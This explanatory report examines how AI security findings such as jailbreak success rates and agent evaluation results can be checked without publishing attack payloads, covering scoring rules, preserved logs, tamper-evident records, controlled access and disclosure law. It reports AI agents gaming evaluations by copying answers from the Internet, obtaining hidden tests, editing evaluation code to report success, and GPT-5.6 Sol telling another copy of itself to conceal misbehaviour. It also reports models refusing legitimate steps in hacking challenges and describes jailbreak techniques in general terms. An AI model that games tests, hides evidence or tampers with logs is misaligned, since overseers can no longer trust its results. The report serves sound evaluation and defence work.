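# Verifying AI security findings without publishing the attack

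## What a security finding consists of and why parts of it are withheld

An AI security evaluation tests either how well an AI system resists attack or how capable it is of attacking others. The resulting finding is a claim that a named system did or did not show a security-relevant behaviour under stated conditions. For example, a specially worded input might get a language model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse, which is called a jailbreak, or the model might break into a test network. Companies cite such findings when they release a model, and Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) observe in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that published safety claims increasingly shape governance and public trust.

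AI security findings are hard to check because the operational details needed to repeat a test (its prompts, code, settings and steps) would often also let someone carry out the attack. Most of the concern is about the payload, the reusable part of an attack that works against other targets with little change. Evaluators therefore leave material out of their reports, and readers have to judge the claim without it.

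### The parts of a finding

In an invented example, a laboratory announces that system S failed 30 of 100 attack cases. Each case is an input that the laboratory wrote to detect some weakness (the tested property), and S fails when it does what the attacker wants. To check this result, an outsider needs the exact version of S, its settings, the 100 cases, the number of runs per case, the raw outputs, and the rule used to sort those outputs into failures and passes.

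The version matters because one product name often covers several models. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) tested several dated releases of OpenAI's models, making 1,000 attack attempts of 16 types on each, and counted an attempt as successful when the model revealed a secret key that its instructions told it to protect. One release of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.63% of attempts and a later one in 16.11%. The paper also reviewed 72 peer-reviewed papers on language models and security from 2023 and 2024, and found that 73.6% did not identify their model precisely and that none of those discussed the omission.

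Settings can change the result even more. Many people run open models in compressed form, with their numbers stored at lower precision. For CodeLlama, a small coding model, Evertz and colleagues measured a success rate of 19.39% at full precision and 58.16% in a 4-bit version from the same distributor. The rate was 15.49% in a second distributor's 4-bit version.

The number of runs matters because language models choose their words partly at random. If each attempt on a case succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1%, ninety attempts bring that chance to about 60%, even though the attack has not improved. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) give this example in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They also sent 50 harmful requests, in plain wording and with no jailbreak, to the open model Llama 2. With one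 response per request, none counted as a success. With 100 responses per request, the success rate was 100% under a lenient scoring rule and 50% under a stricter one. So "30 of 100" could describe a system that failed in thirty cases on the only try, or a much more resistant one that failed in each of those thirty cases once in a hundred tries.

A set of 100 test cases may contain fewer than 100 distinct tests. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) found that 24 of the 520 prompts in AdvBench, a popular set of harmful requests, are requests for bomb-making instructions. They also found a prompt in another set that GPT-4 answers readily because the request is not forbidden.

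The remaining parts are the scoring rule and the raw outputs. The rule defines what counts as a failure. If the raw outputs were kept, an outsider who thinks the rule is too generous can re-score them, which means applying a different rule without running the system again.

### Repeatability, reproduction and replication

Researchers use several terms for getting a result again, and they use them inconsistently. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2024), in *What Do Machine Learning Researchers Mean by "Reproducible"?*, remark that it is often unclear what a given paper means by reproducibility. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the professional society that publishes many of the field's conference papers, needs fixed definitions because it awards badges to papers whose results others have confirmed. ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) gives version 1.1 of the two main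 definitions. A result is reproduced when a different team obtains it with the same experimental set-up, which in computing means the original authors' materials. It is replicated when a different team obtains it with materials it developed independently. ACM used these two words the other way round until 2020, so readers can misread older papers. The definition of repeatability did not change. According to ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), it means that the same team, with the same set-up, can reliably repeat its own computation.

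For system S, repeatability means that the laboratory reruns its 100 cases and again gets about 30 failures. Reproduction means that an outside team uses the laboratory's cases, code and settings and also gets about 30. Replication means that an outside team writes its own cases for the same weakness and finds a consistent failure rate. The results need not match exactly, because ACM asks only for agreement within a tolerance that suits the type of experiment. If every case had a 30% chance of failing, the count would vary from run to run with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.3 × 0.7), or about 4.6, so a second run with 25 or 35 failures would be consistent with the first.

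Replication, unlike reproduction, does not require the withheld material, but its results are harder to interpret. If the outside team finds 5 failures instead of 30, the original finding may be wrong, or the team may have written weaker attacks. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* that a failure to replicate does not necessarily mean the original results are false. They also caution that reproduction repeats any mistake in the original code. If a faulty scoring script produced the 30 failures, anyone who reruns it will get the same result.

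### Misuse, and training against the test

Evaluators withhold material for two reasons. A reader may use the published attack on real systems, or a developer may train its model on the published cases. The model then passes those cases even though the underlying weakness remains, so the test no longer detects it.

This second reason applies even where the material poses little risk of misuse. Souly and colleagues built a public set of 313 forbidden requests, each of which a person with Internet access could answer well within an hour, so that publishing a model's responses would reveal nothing new. A developer can still train a model to refuse those 313 requests and report an excellent score. Evertz and colleagues measured this kind of effect on a related task, identifying vulnerable code. When they leaked 20% of the test data into the model's training, its F1 score (a measure from 0 to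 1 that balances false alarms against misses) rose by roughly 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost linearly with the amount leaked. This was a laboratory simulation, so the exact figure may not apply to jailbreak tests. Outsiders also can't easily detect the practice in commercial models, because no major developer adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and the tests it reports, according to a 2025 transparency index cited by Vishwarupe and colleagues.

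The two reasons bear unevenly on the six parts of a finding.

| Part | Does publication help an attacker? | Does publication help a developer train against the test? |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Hardly | No |
| Settings | Rarely, unless they include the attack tool's own configuration | Rarely |
| Test cases | Yes, where they contain a working payload | Yes |
| Number of runs | Hardly | No |
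| Raw outputs | Sometimes, where they contain dangerous instructions or attack code | Partly, since outputs often echo the case |
| Scoring rule | Hardly | Partly, since a developer can tune answers to satisfy the rule |

An evaluator who has good reason to withhold the cases has much weaker reasons to withhold the version, the number of runs or the scoring rule, yet reports often omit these too.

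### Why a flaw in a model is different

Security researchers have long published flaws in ordinary software. The maker fixes the code and ships an update, and once most users have installed it, the details do limited harm. Two things complicate this process when the flaw is in an AI model.

A weakness in one model may carry over to others. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, an attack that reuses a single fixed template succeeded, under the stricter scoring rule, on 30% of requests to Llama 2, 32% to Vicuna and 50% to Qwen3. The maker of one model cannot repair the other two, so publishing on one company's schedule may expose another's customers. But attacks carry over unevenly. A different attack in the same tests succeeded on 44% of requests to Vicuna, 2% to Qwen3 and none to Llama 2. Evertz and colleagues found that 47.2% of the papers they reviewed generalised, at least in part, to models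 they had not tested, without enough evidence. An evaluator who withholds a payload to protect other systems should ideally have tried it on some of them.

The other difference concerns weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. A developer that releases its weights for download can publish a better version later, but it cannot recall the copies other people already have, and those people can alter their copies. Souly and colleagues used a model called Dolphin in their experiments because it often gave high-quality harmful answers. Dolphin is a variant of the open model Mixtral that somebody had trained specifically to remove its safety training.

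A model that runs only on its maker's servers is easier to repair, but findings about it are harder to check. Evertz and colleagues note that vendors frequently harden their models against attack without changing the model's name. If an outsider repeats the test on system S a month later and sees 5 failures, the original finding may have been exaggerated or the vendor may have repaired the model, and the outsider may have no way to tell which.

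### What happened when outsiders checked

Olszewski and colleagues made the largest early attempt to measure how well published results in this area can be reproduced. They collected 744 papers that used machine learning from the four leading computer security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Two reviewers first recorded whether each paper's method, data and code were available. The team then tried to run whatever code it could find, allowing an hour for repairs and ten hours for training a model, and accepted results within 5% of the published figure. The work took about eight person-years.

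About 40% of the papers supplied code. Of that code, 56% did not run, 20% ran and gave the published results, and most of the rest ran with pieces missing. The team could therefore confirm about 8% of the papers from their own materials. Code that does not run within an hour does not prove that a result is wrong, and most of these papers did not report attacks on language models. The figures on withheld data are more relevant to secrecy. Of 269 papers that did not make their data available, 243 gave no reason. A few had legitimate grounds, citing sensitive or proprietary data.

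Later measurements of reproducibility are no better. Olszewski, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences*, extended the method to 2,009 papers from four applied security conferences between 2013 and 2023. They found code or data for 579, got 35% of these to run, and concluded that 3.9% of all the papers had materials that reproduced a result. Commercial language models add further difficulties. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering Studies* (2025) covers 69 studies outside security. Five were fit for a reproduction attempt, of which two reproduced in part and none in full. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, found that of 24 AI systems that carry out research by themselves, 83% came with code but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution logs that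 a reviewer needs to retrace a run.

These surveys count missing and broken materials, but when materials are available, a check can also reveal problems with the finding itself, as a dispute over one jailbreak shows. An earlier paper had claimed that merely translating harmful requests into a little-used language defeated GPT-4's safeguards 43% of the time, and it printed part of a response that looked like dangerous instructions. Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the result. GPT-4 did produce text, but they found the full responses generally vacuous or incoherent, with no usable information in the case the earlier paper had shown. They saw the same pattern in several other jailbreaks.

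The disagreement arose from the scoring rule. Many jailbreak papers counted any response without an explicit refusal as a success. StrongREJECT, the benchmark that Souly and colleagues built in reply, scores a refusal as zero and any other response by how specific and convincing it is. To test this rule, they had five people rate 1,361 responses and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. Compared with these ratings, a simple search for refusal phrases overstated success by 0.484 on average, against 0.012 for StrongREJECT. The phrase search also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, partly because jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training also tend to make its answers worse.

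Nguyen and colleagues found the same gap two years later, on other models. Translation attacks scored 96.0% when the researchers searched responses for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when a second language model applied StrongREJECT's criteria, which moved them from first to last among eight types of attack. The researchers then read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. They don't claim statistical significance and didn't check their model judge against human ratings, so neither figure can be taken as the true rate. Reading the raw outputs gave firmer evidence, and a reader who had only the success rate could not have done that.

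### The case for openness and the case for withholding

Those who favour full publication can point to this episode, in which Souly and colleagues tested the claim without needing anyone's permission. ACM argues more generally that when materials are public, any interested party may audit them and others can build on the work. Publication also lets defenders run the attack on their own systems to see whether they are exposed, without waiting for the evaluator or the model's maker to tell them. Secrecy can also hide weak work, since a reader cannot tell whether a report left out its cases for safety or because they were poor. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion" in AI safety, in which the claims with the greatest consequences are often the least reproducible. Theirs is a position paper, and the ratings behind that phrase are partly their own judgement, but the 243 unexplained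 omissions also support it.

The argument for withholding an attack is that evaluators can publish it later but cannot take it back once it is public. An attacker can use a working payload the day it appears, while defenders have to repair every affected system, and no general repair exists for downloaded weights. Publication also makes the attack less useful as a test, so the first public check may be the last meaningful one. Publishing materials does not reliably allow others to check a finding, since more than half of the code Olszewski and colleagues obtained did not run. Checking does not always require a public release either. ACM, for example, grants one of its badges to materials that only the reviewers have seen.

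How much an evaluator can withhold depends on how many people must be able to check a claim before others should believe it. If a few competent and disinterested people are enough, the evaluator can keep the payload private and lose little. But readers then have to trust those people, who are usually chosen by whoever controls the material. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that some material must stay private, and propose three tiers of disclosure that tie the strength of a claim to the access reviewers had. Whether or not those tiers are the right ones, an evaluator who shows less should claim less. For system S, that means nearly always publishing the version, settings, number of runs and scoring rule, and debating only whether to withhold the cases and outputs.

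Six kinds of evidence can substitute for the parts kept private. A preserved record keeps the inputs, outputs, settings, versions, times and scores of a test so someone can examine or re-score them later. Controlled access gives approved outsiders the withheld material, or the system itself, under stated conditions. An independent evaluator, a person or organisation outside the developer, tests the system or examines the evidence and reports its own conclusions. Coordinated disclosure delays publication until the people who can fix the flaw have had an agreed time to do so. A sanitised case keeps the tested property but omits the payload. Cryptographic and hardware proofs let an outsider confirm a specific statement about a test, such as which program ran, without seeing the secret material.

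## Preserved records: checking a result without running the test again

If an evaluator keeps a full record of a test, other people can question the result without access to the system. They can read what the system did, re-score the stored outputs, and look for runs the evaluator left out. A record only describes past runs, so it can't show whether the system would do the same thing again.

Most recent work on such records deals with agents, AI systems that work in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as running a command, other software carries it out, and the model reads the result before choosing the next one. The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up its scaffold. A run can last thousands of steps, but many published tests reduce it to a pass or a fail. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026)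 that a reader can't tell from this result alone whether the agent solved the task, found a shortcut, or did something dangerous on the way to a correct answer.

### What the record should contain

Inspect, an open-source testing tool from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), writes a log file for every test it runs. The table below draws on the tool's reference page, UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*, and applies it to system S, the invented system that failed 30 of 100 attack cases.

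| What to keep | What an Inspect log holds | What an outsider can't settle without it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Name, server address, model arguments, any switch to a fallback model | Which release of S failed |
| Instructions | The input and the whole conversation, including any system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) | Whether S had orders to resist the attack |
| Tools and scaffold | Name and parameters of each component that drives the agent | Whether S was safe or merely badly equipped |
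| Environment | Type and configuration of the sandbox (the isolated test computer), set-up script, software versions, code revision | Whether a broken set-up caused the result |
| Sampling settings | Generation settings, repeats per case, limits on tokens and time, mid-run changes | Whether S had one try per case or a hundred |
| Behaviour | Every message, tool call and other event | Whether the score fits what S did |
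| Times | Start and finish of the test and of each case | Whether the vendor updated S during the test |
| Scoring | The scorer and its settings, each score with its explanation, and earlier values of any edited score | Which rule produced "30" |
| Human judgements | Score changes, with author, time and reason | Who overruled the automatic scorer |
| Excluded runs | Counts of planned, completed and unscored cases, errors, retries, and withdrawn cases with reasons | Whether "100" means all the cases |

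Some of these entries can lack details needed to check the result. An undated product name doesn't identify which release of the model was tested. The sandbox configuration may name a container image, which packages the files and programs for the test, by a label that later points to different contents, so a careful evaluator also records the image's hash (a short code computed from its contents). Where several people rated an output, the evaluator should keep each person's verdict as well as the final score.

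Default settings can also leave gaps. According to UK AISI's *Log Files*, Inspect keeps the raw exchange with the model's server only for errors and the first few calls to each model, unless the evaluator chooses to keep every exchange. Inspect saves the conversation either way, but the raw exchange is better evidence of what the model received. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions are hard to reconstruct afterwards because they come from the test, the scaffold and the model's provider. They also want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

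Text that looks trivial can matter. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a test of harmful agent behaviour in which error messages included a file path containing the word "benchmark". The path revealed to the model that it was in a test, and researchers noticed only later. They could not have found this in a record that left out the tool outputs.

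A record this complete contains the payload, because the attack cases are the inputs, but the evaluator can split the record and publish only part of it. Inspect can write out the headers of its log files, which hold the settings and overall scores but no individual cases. An evaluator could publish those headers after checking that the settings don't reveal the attack. Inspect's case summaries are less suitable for publication because they include the text of each input.

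*Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) proposes a format that allows for such splits. Each published score comes with the rule that produced it and a list of what the analysis ignored or dropped. The publisher also states whether the record is available in full, redacted, under restricted access, or only as a description, and explains any omission.

### Applying a different rule to the same outputs

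Masters and colleagues tested how much the scoring rule matters by applying different rules to the same stored outputs. Scores changed by up to 20.9 percentage points. On τ-bench, a customer-service test for agents, the choice of grader determined whether GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher. On a test of machine-learning engineering, the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of a pass and 13.3% under another.

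Masters and colleagues also reanalyzed the public data from GAP, a test of whether agents use tools safely, without running a model. They found that 20.6% of the responses certified as safe were accompanied by forbidden tool calls, a figure the original publication had not reported.

Preserved records can't resolve a dispute over scoring when nobody publishes the outputs. One set of evaluation code gave LLaMA-65B a score of 63.7 on a well-known multiple-choice exam, and another gave the same model weights 48.8. Neither of the groups that ran the evaluations published the prompts, outputs and grading inputs that a third party would need to recompute the scores.

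Leaving out runs can distort a score as much as changing the rule. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for testing and training AI systems and found none that reported the number of failed, crashed or skipped runs beside the main score. Most dropped such runs without a visible count, and some counted them as ordinary failures by the model without saying so. In a security test, counting a crashed run as a failed attack can make a system look safer. If 40 of system S's 100 cases crashed before scoring and the laboratory recorded them as attacks that S resisted, then S's 30 failures came from only 60 real attempts, a rate of 50% rather than 30%. A reader would need the count of unscored cases to notice the difference.

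### Errors that log reviews have found

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking run from Princeton University, is one of the largest efforts to keep and review such records. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, with nine models on nine tests of coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a cost of about $40,000. They released all the logs. They then had a language model check 1,634 transcripts from three of the tests against written criteria, and read a sample of the cases it flagged.

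In eight cases an agent had found the test's answers online instead of working them out. In roughly 40% of failed tasks the agent had run into at least one problem with the set-up, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, which may not have caused the failure. Log analysis of a fourth test, the airline part of τ-bench, showed that one scaffold's built-in examples included actual test questions, and the team withdrew its results for that scaffold. The human check covered flagged transcripts, so it measured false alarms better than misses, and unflagged problems may remain.

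An outsider also found errors in HAL's own scoring a year later, using the released logs. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, compared two scaffolds on the airline test. HAL's general-purpose scaffold had scored 13 points below one written for the test. But the test's grader runs only when a conversation formally ends, and the general-purpose agent often stopped without formally ending it. The grader had run on 51% of the agent's conversations, and HAL had recorded the rest as failures. When Liu applied the test's own rule to all the agent's conversations, its accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43 and the gap closed.

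Much of that gain came from tasks that the rule counts as passed if the agent leaves the database unchanged. On tasks that required a change, the rise was smaller, from 0.28 to 0.33. Liu's paper is a single-author preprint, but HAL's maintainers reproduced this error and two others on their own archive within five weeks.

Re-scoring can introduce new errors. Liu also examined τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench. It has a command for re-scoring old files under new rules. For four files, the command misread the type of test and rebuilt the environment without some of its tools. Scores fell by 59 to 82 points, but the command printed a result without reporting an error. Liu's first count of ungraded conversations was also wrong and needed a public correction. Before reporting a different score, an outsider should therefore confirm that their scoring code reproduces the original score under the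 original rule, and they should publish that code with the new score.

None of these leaderboards measures resistance to attack, but logs have also changed how people interpret security tests. Dubois and colleagues ran 40 hacking challenges from a set called Cybench ten times each and got unexpectedly low scores. In the transcripts, they found that models had refused key steps, often calling them too dangerous, or had stopped halfway. A low score with these causes doesn't show that a model lacks the skill. A search for phrases such as "sorry" missed many of the refusals because the models worded them in different ways.

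Logs can also show that a score is too high. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, describes a review of Cybench transcripts by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST. The review found three instances of GPT-5 taking a solution from the Internet and one of OpenAI's o3 doing so. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that AISI also found cheating by newer models on cyber tests, in 67 of GPT-5.4's 475 runs (14.1%), 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's. AISI saw no clear sign that more capable models cheat more often. Its rates aren't directly comparable with the NIST counts, which covered only answers found online.

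### GPT-5.6 Sol: one set of runs, three estimates

In June 2026, the result of an evaluation by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, depended on how it treated such runs. METR was measuring the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

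METR counts a run as cheating when the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some runs, the model obtained hidden tests or expected answers.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
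| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The estimate depends heavily on the rule for scoring cheating runs because METR fits the estimate to successes and failures across tasks of different lengths, and only a few tasks are long. Changing the verdict on a handful of long tasks shifts the task length at which the success rate falls to half. Discarding the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the interval runs from 13 hours to more than a year.

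METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer notes that 11.3 hours would put the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. METR had a standard rule, which protects it from the suspicion that it picked the most convenient number afterwards, but the right rule depends on the purpose. Cheating should count as failure if the question is whether the model can do honest software work. But someone worried about its ability to break into systems would want to read the cheating runs closely, since finding and exploiting a bug in a test environment takes some of the same skill.

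METR published all three estimates, so readers can see how much the result depends on the rule. To check whether METR classified a particular run correctly, they would need the transcript and the task's instructions. METR also believes that the scaffold's prompts and the tasks' exact wording can affect how often a model cheats, which is another reason to keep both in the record.

### Why running the test again may not settle it

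A reader who doubts a record often can't repeat the test exactly, even when everyone cooperates, because random choices accumulate over a long run. If an agent had a 99% chance of making the same choice at each step, it would repeat a 200-step run exactly about 13% of the time (0.99^200). Fixing the random seed helps when the tester controls the whole system, but on a company's servers, small differences in how the hardware groups and rounds calculations can still change the text the agent produces.

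The model may have changed as well. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the same address for requests. They also found that services that pass requests on to several providers could, by default, serve differently compressed versions of a model under one name. Once a provider ends public access to a version, outsiders can't run it unless the developer has released the weights.

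The software around a model can also change. During HAL's evaluations, OpenAI removed one setting from its interface for two models, and several scaffolds stopped working. Masters and colleagues note that tool interfaces, software libraries and server defaults can also change before a second team begins its test. That team must also pay for all the runs again. Masters and colleagues conclude that for agents "an unpreserved rollout batch is in practice a lost rollout batch" (a rollout is one complete run).

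Replaying the agent's recorded actions in a fresh copy of the environment takes fewer resources because it doesn't call the model. The tester checks whether the actions lead to the recorded result. This can expose a faulty grader or an incomplete log, but it can't show that the model would choose those actions again. If the original evaluator ran each case many times, the record shows how often the behaviour occurred, but only for the version and settings tested. To find out whether the behaviour persists, someone has to run the system again.

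### Protecting the record from changes

All of this assumes that the record is accurate, but an agent with access to its own log may be able to alter it. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which agents modified evaluation code so that it reported success whatever they did. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, also involved altered transcripts. A log that the tested agent could write to is weak evidence that the agent did nothing wrong, although an incriminating entry in it may still be informative.

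Logs can also be wrong by accident. On HAL's airline test, the grader checked each result by carrying out the correct actions in the environment the agent had used, and the environment added them to the agent's list of actions. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of 2,334 records. In 58 of these, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed it completing the full correct sequence. Liu recommends labelling every action with its source and running the grader in a separate environment.

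The basic protection is separate logging, in which a program outside the sandbox records each request to the model and each command the model issues. The agent has no permission to access that program or its files. The evaluator can then send the entries to append-only storage, which accepts new entries but blocks changes and deletions for a set period. This protects the records from the agent and from careless staff, but less so from an evaluator who controls the storage and its settings.

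Chained hashes make later changes visible. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text produces a different code. The logging program computes the code for each entry from the entry itself together with the previous code:

h₁ = H(entry₁), h₂ = H(h₁, entry₂), h₃ = H(h₂, entry₃), and so on.

If someone alters entry 2, h₂ and every code after it no longer match. That person could hide the change by recomputing the whole chain, so the evaluator should send the latest code to an outsider as the test proceeds. Sending the final code also makes it possible to detect entries removed from the end. This amounts to a hash commitment (explained in the section on cryptographic proofs) and reveals nothing of practical use about the payload.

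An intact chain proves only that nobody changed the entries after the program wrote them. It can't show that the entries were true or that the evaluator logged every run. A laboratory could test system S five times, log each attempt separately and disclose only the one with the fewest failures. Records held by someone else make this harder. Inspect stores the identification numbers that many providers assign to requests, so a willing provider could confirm that the requests took place and perhaps say how many others the laboratory made.

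Evaluators also need a way to correct honest mistakes. When someone changes a score with Inspect's score-editing function, the log keeps the original value along with the editor's name, the time and the reason. But editors supply their own names, and anyone with permission to write the file can replace it, so this history is more useful to honest colleagues than to outsiders who doubt the result. Adding the correction as a new entry in a protected log avoids this problem. HAL left its archives unchanged and put notices on its website, which won't reach people who had already downloaded the data. Liu suggests including a file of known errors in the archive.

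### What the law requires developers to keep

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The act makes them publish safety documents, which they may redact to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to keep information covers what was removed from a published document. Summarising a test in one paragraph may not count as redacting the transcripts, so the act may not require a developer to keep them.

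New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act went further in the version the legislature passed in June 2025. It required developers to record their tests and results in enough detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure, and to keep those records for as long as they deployed the model plus five years. Later amendments largely modeled the act on California's law, so descriptions of the 2025 bill are an unreliable guide to what developers in New York will have to keep when the act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

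The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and document adversarial testing. The general-purpose AI code of practice (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model reaches the market. Their reports to the EU AI Office must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the office can ask for more. Five samples may be enough to expose a careless scoring rule, but they are unlikely to reveal rare behaviour. If a model misbehaves in 2% of runs, five random samples have about a 10% chance of including one of those runs.

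## Controlled access: letting approved outsiders repeat the test

Some doubts about a finding remain until someone runs the test again, and outsiders need controlled access to the withheld cases, the system, or both to run it. They can attempt a reproduction if they have the laboratory's 100 attack cases and the right version of system S. If they have only the system, they can write their own cases and attempt a replication.

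### The main arrangements

The simplest arrangement is a gated dataset. ImmPort, a US repository of immunology data, uses one for clinical and genetic records that are too sensitive to share openly. Researchers verify their identity, get approval for their intended use, sign a data use agreement, and then download the files. An outsider approved in the same way could download the laboratory's 100 cases, read each one, judge whether it tests what the laboratory claims, and run it on S or any other model. The laboratory would know who had a copy, but only the agreement would stop that person from passing it on.

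Some owners keep the data on their own computers instead. SOMAR, a social media archive at the University of Michigan, lets approved researchers use certain datasets only inside a virtual environment that it hosts. Researchers can read the material there, but taking a copy away is much harder.

A laboratory that doesn't want outsiders to read its cases can put them on a server. Outsiders submit something to test, such as another model, a defence for S or a new scoring rule, and the server runs it on the hidden cases and returns the scores. This makes it harder to train against the test, but outsiders can't tell whether the cases are any good because they see only the scores. The host also has to limit submissions, because a developer who could submit a hundred slightly different models could keep the one with the best score, and so fit the hidden cases without reading them. If the submitted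 model runs on its developer's own servers, that developer receives every hidden case as a request and could store it. Some hosts also keep the evidence behind a published score for later checks, as the benchmarking consortium MLCommons does.

With early or deeper model access, the developer lets outside evaluators test the system itself, often before release. The evaluators usually connect over the network but get options that customers don't, such as a version with its safety filters switched off. They bring their own tests and may never see the developer's.

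In on-site work, evaluators use the developer's equipment on its premises. Other industries handle sensitive inspections this way, with document review rooms, escorts and personnel checks. On-site work suits material that the developer would never send out, but the evaluators have to trust computers that the developer set up.

| Arrangement | What the outsider sees | What the owner of the material sees |
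|---|---|---|
| Gated dataset | All the cases | Who has a copy, but not what they do with it |
| Hosted server | Scores | Everything submitted, and every result |
| Early or deeper model access | The system's outputs, and sometimes its internal workings | Often the evaluator's requests, which contain its test cases |
| On-site work | Whatever the developer makes available there | Potentially everything the evaluator does |

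### What evaluators miss when access is thin

Saying that an outsider "had access" to a model reveals little about how thoroughly they could test it. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and the time allowed. They combine the three into proposed access levels, each including everything in the previous one.

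| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Send prompts and read outputs, including the model's written reasoning; use versions without refusal training; switch off safety filters | Train the model further on the evaluator's own data; see the probability the model gives to each word; change how it picks words | Read and change the model's internal states; choose the objective for further training; inspect the safety filters directly |
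| Information | System prompt, topics covered in training, assertions about internal test results, description of safeguards | Detailed test methods, tool configurations, sampling settings | Full internal reports and transcripts, contents of training data, design of the scaffold |
| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |

Researchers call the three depths of model access black-box, grey-box and white-box. Charnock and colleagues match their levels to three standards in the EU's code of practice, based on their own reading of it. The code calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term.

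The main argument for deeper access is that limited access produces false negatives, where evaluators report no dangerous capability when the model has one. A black-box evaluator, who sees only the model's answers to the prompts they try, can test a tiny part of what a user could type. When an attempt fails, the model may lack the skill or may have refused, a filter may have blocked the answer, or the prompt may have been poor. Testing a version without refusal training rules out refusal, and switching off the filters rules out blocking. If the model can still refuse, its written reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal from inability.

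Grey-box access helps evaluators find rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer with a probability of 0.1%. An evaluator who can only sample answers would need about 1,000 attempts on average to see it once, while one who can read the probabilities can find it in a single request. Letting evaluators train the model further gives a better estimate of its maximum capability, which matters if customers or thieves could train it too.

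Evaluators also miss things because they run out of time. Charnock and colleagues say that evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new tests, build suitable tools for the model or rerun tests that failed. The code of practice treats 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. During a longer evaluation, though, the developer may keep changing the model, so evaluators may test a different version from the one it releases.

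Extra access of one kind only partly makes up for a lack of another. Seeing the model's output probabilities saves an evaluator time, because a firm estimate then takes fewer samples. But a team with four days can't make much use of a large set of internal documents, and even full documentation won't reveal a hidden trigger that can only be found by inspecting the model's internals.

Studies of open models support the claim that white-box methods find behaviour that prompting misses. No outside evaluator had piloted such access on a closed commercial model when Charnock and colleagues wrote, so nobody knows how many false negatives it would prevent there. The argument for deeper access applies mainly to reassuring results. An evaluator who breaks into S with prompts alone has shown that S is vulnerable, and deeper access would add little. If the evaluator fails, readers need to know the evaluator's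 level of access to judge how much the failure means.

Even brief information from the developer can help with interpretation. OpenAI once gave METR a statement that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR could not check the statement, but OpenAI would have been in a difficult position if contrary results had come out later.

### When two teams get different results

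Governments have set up AI safety and security institutes, and an international network of them, to make evaluations easier, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report from the British defence think tank RUSI. The US and UK institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, before its release. When several teams test the same model, their results will differ somewhat by chance, and if they do only a few runs, those differences can look like disagreement.

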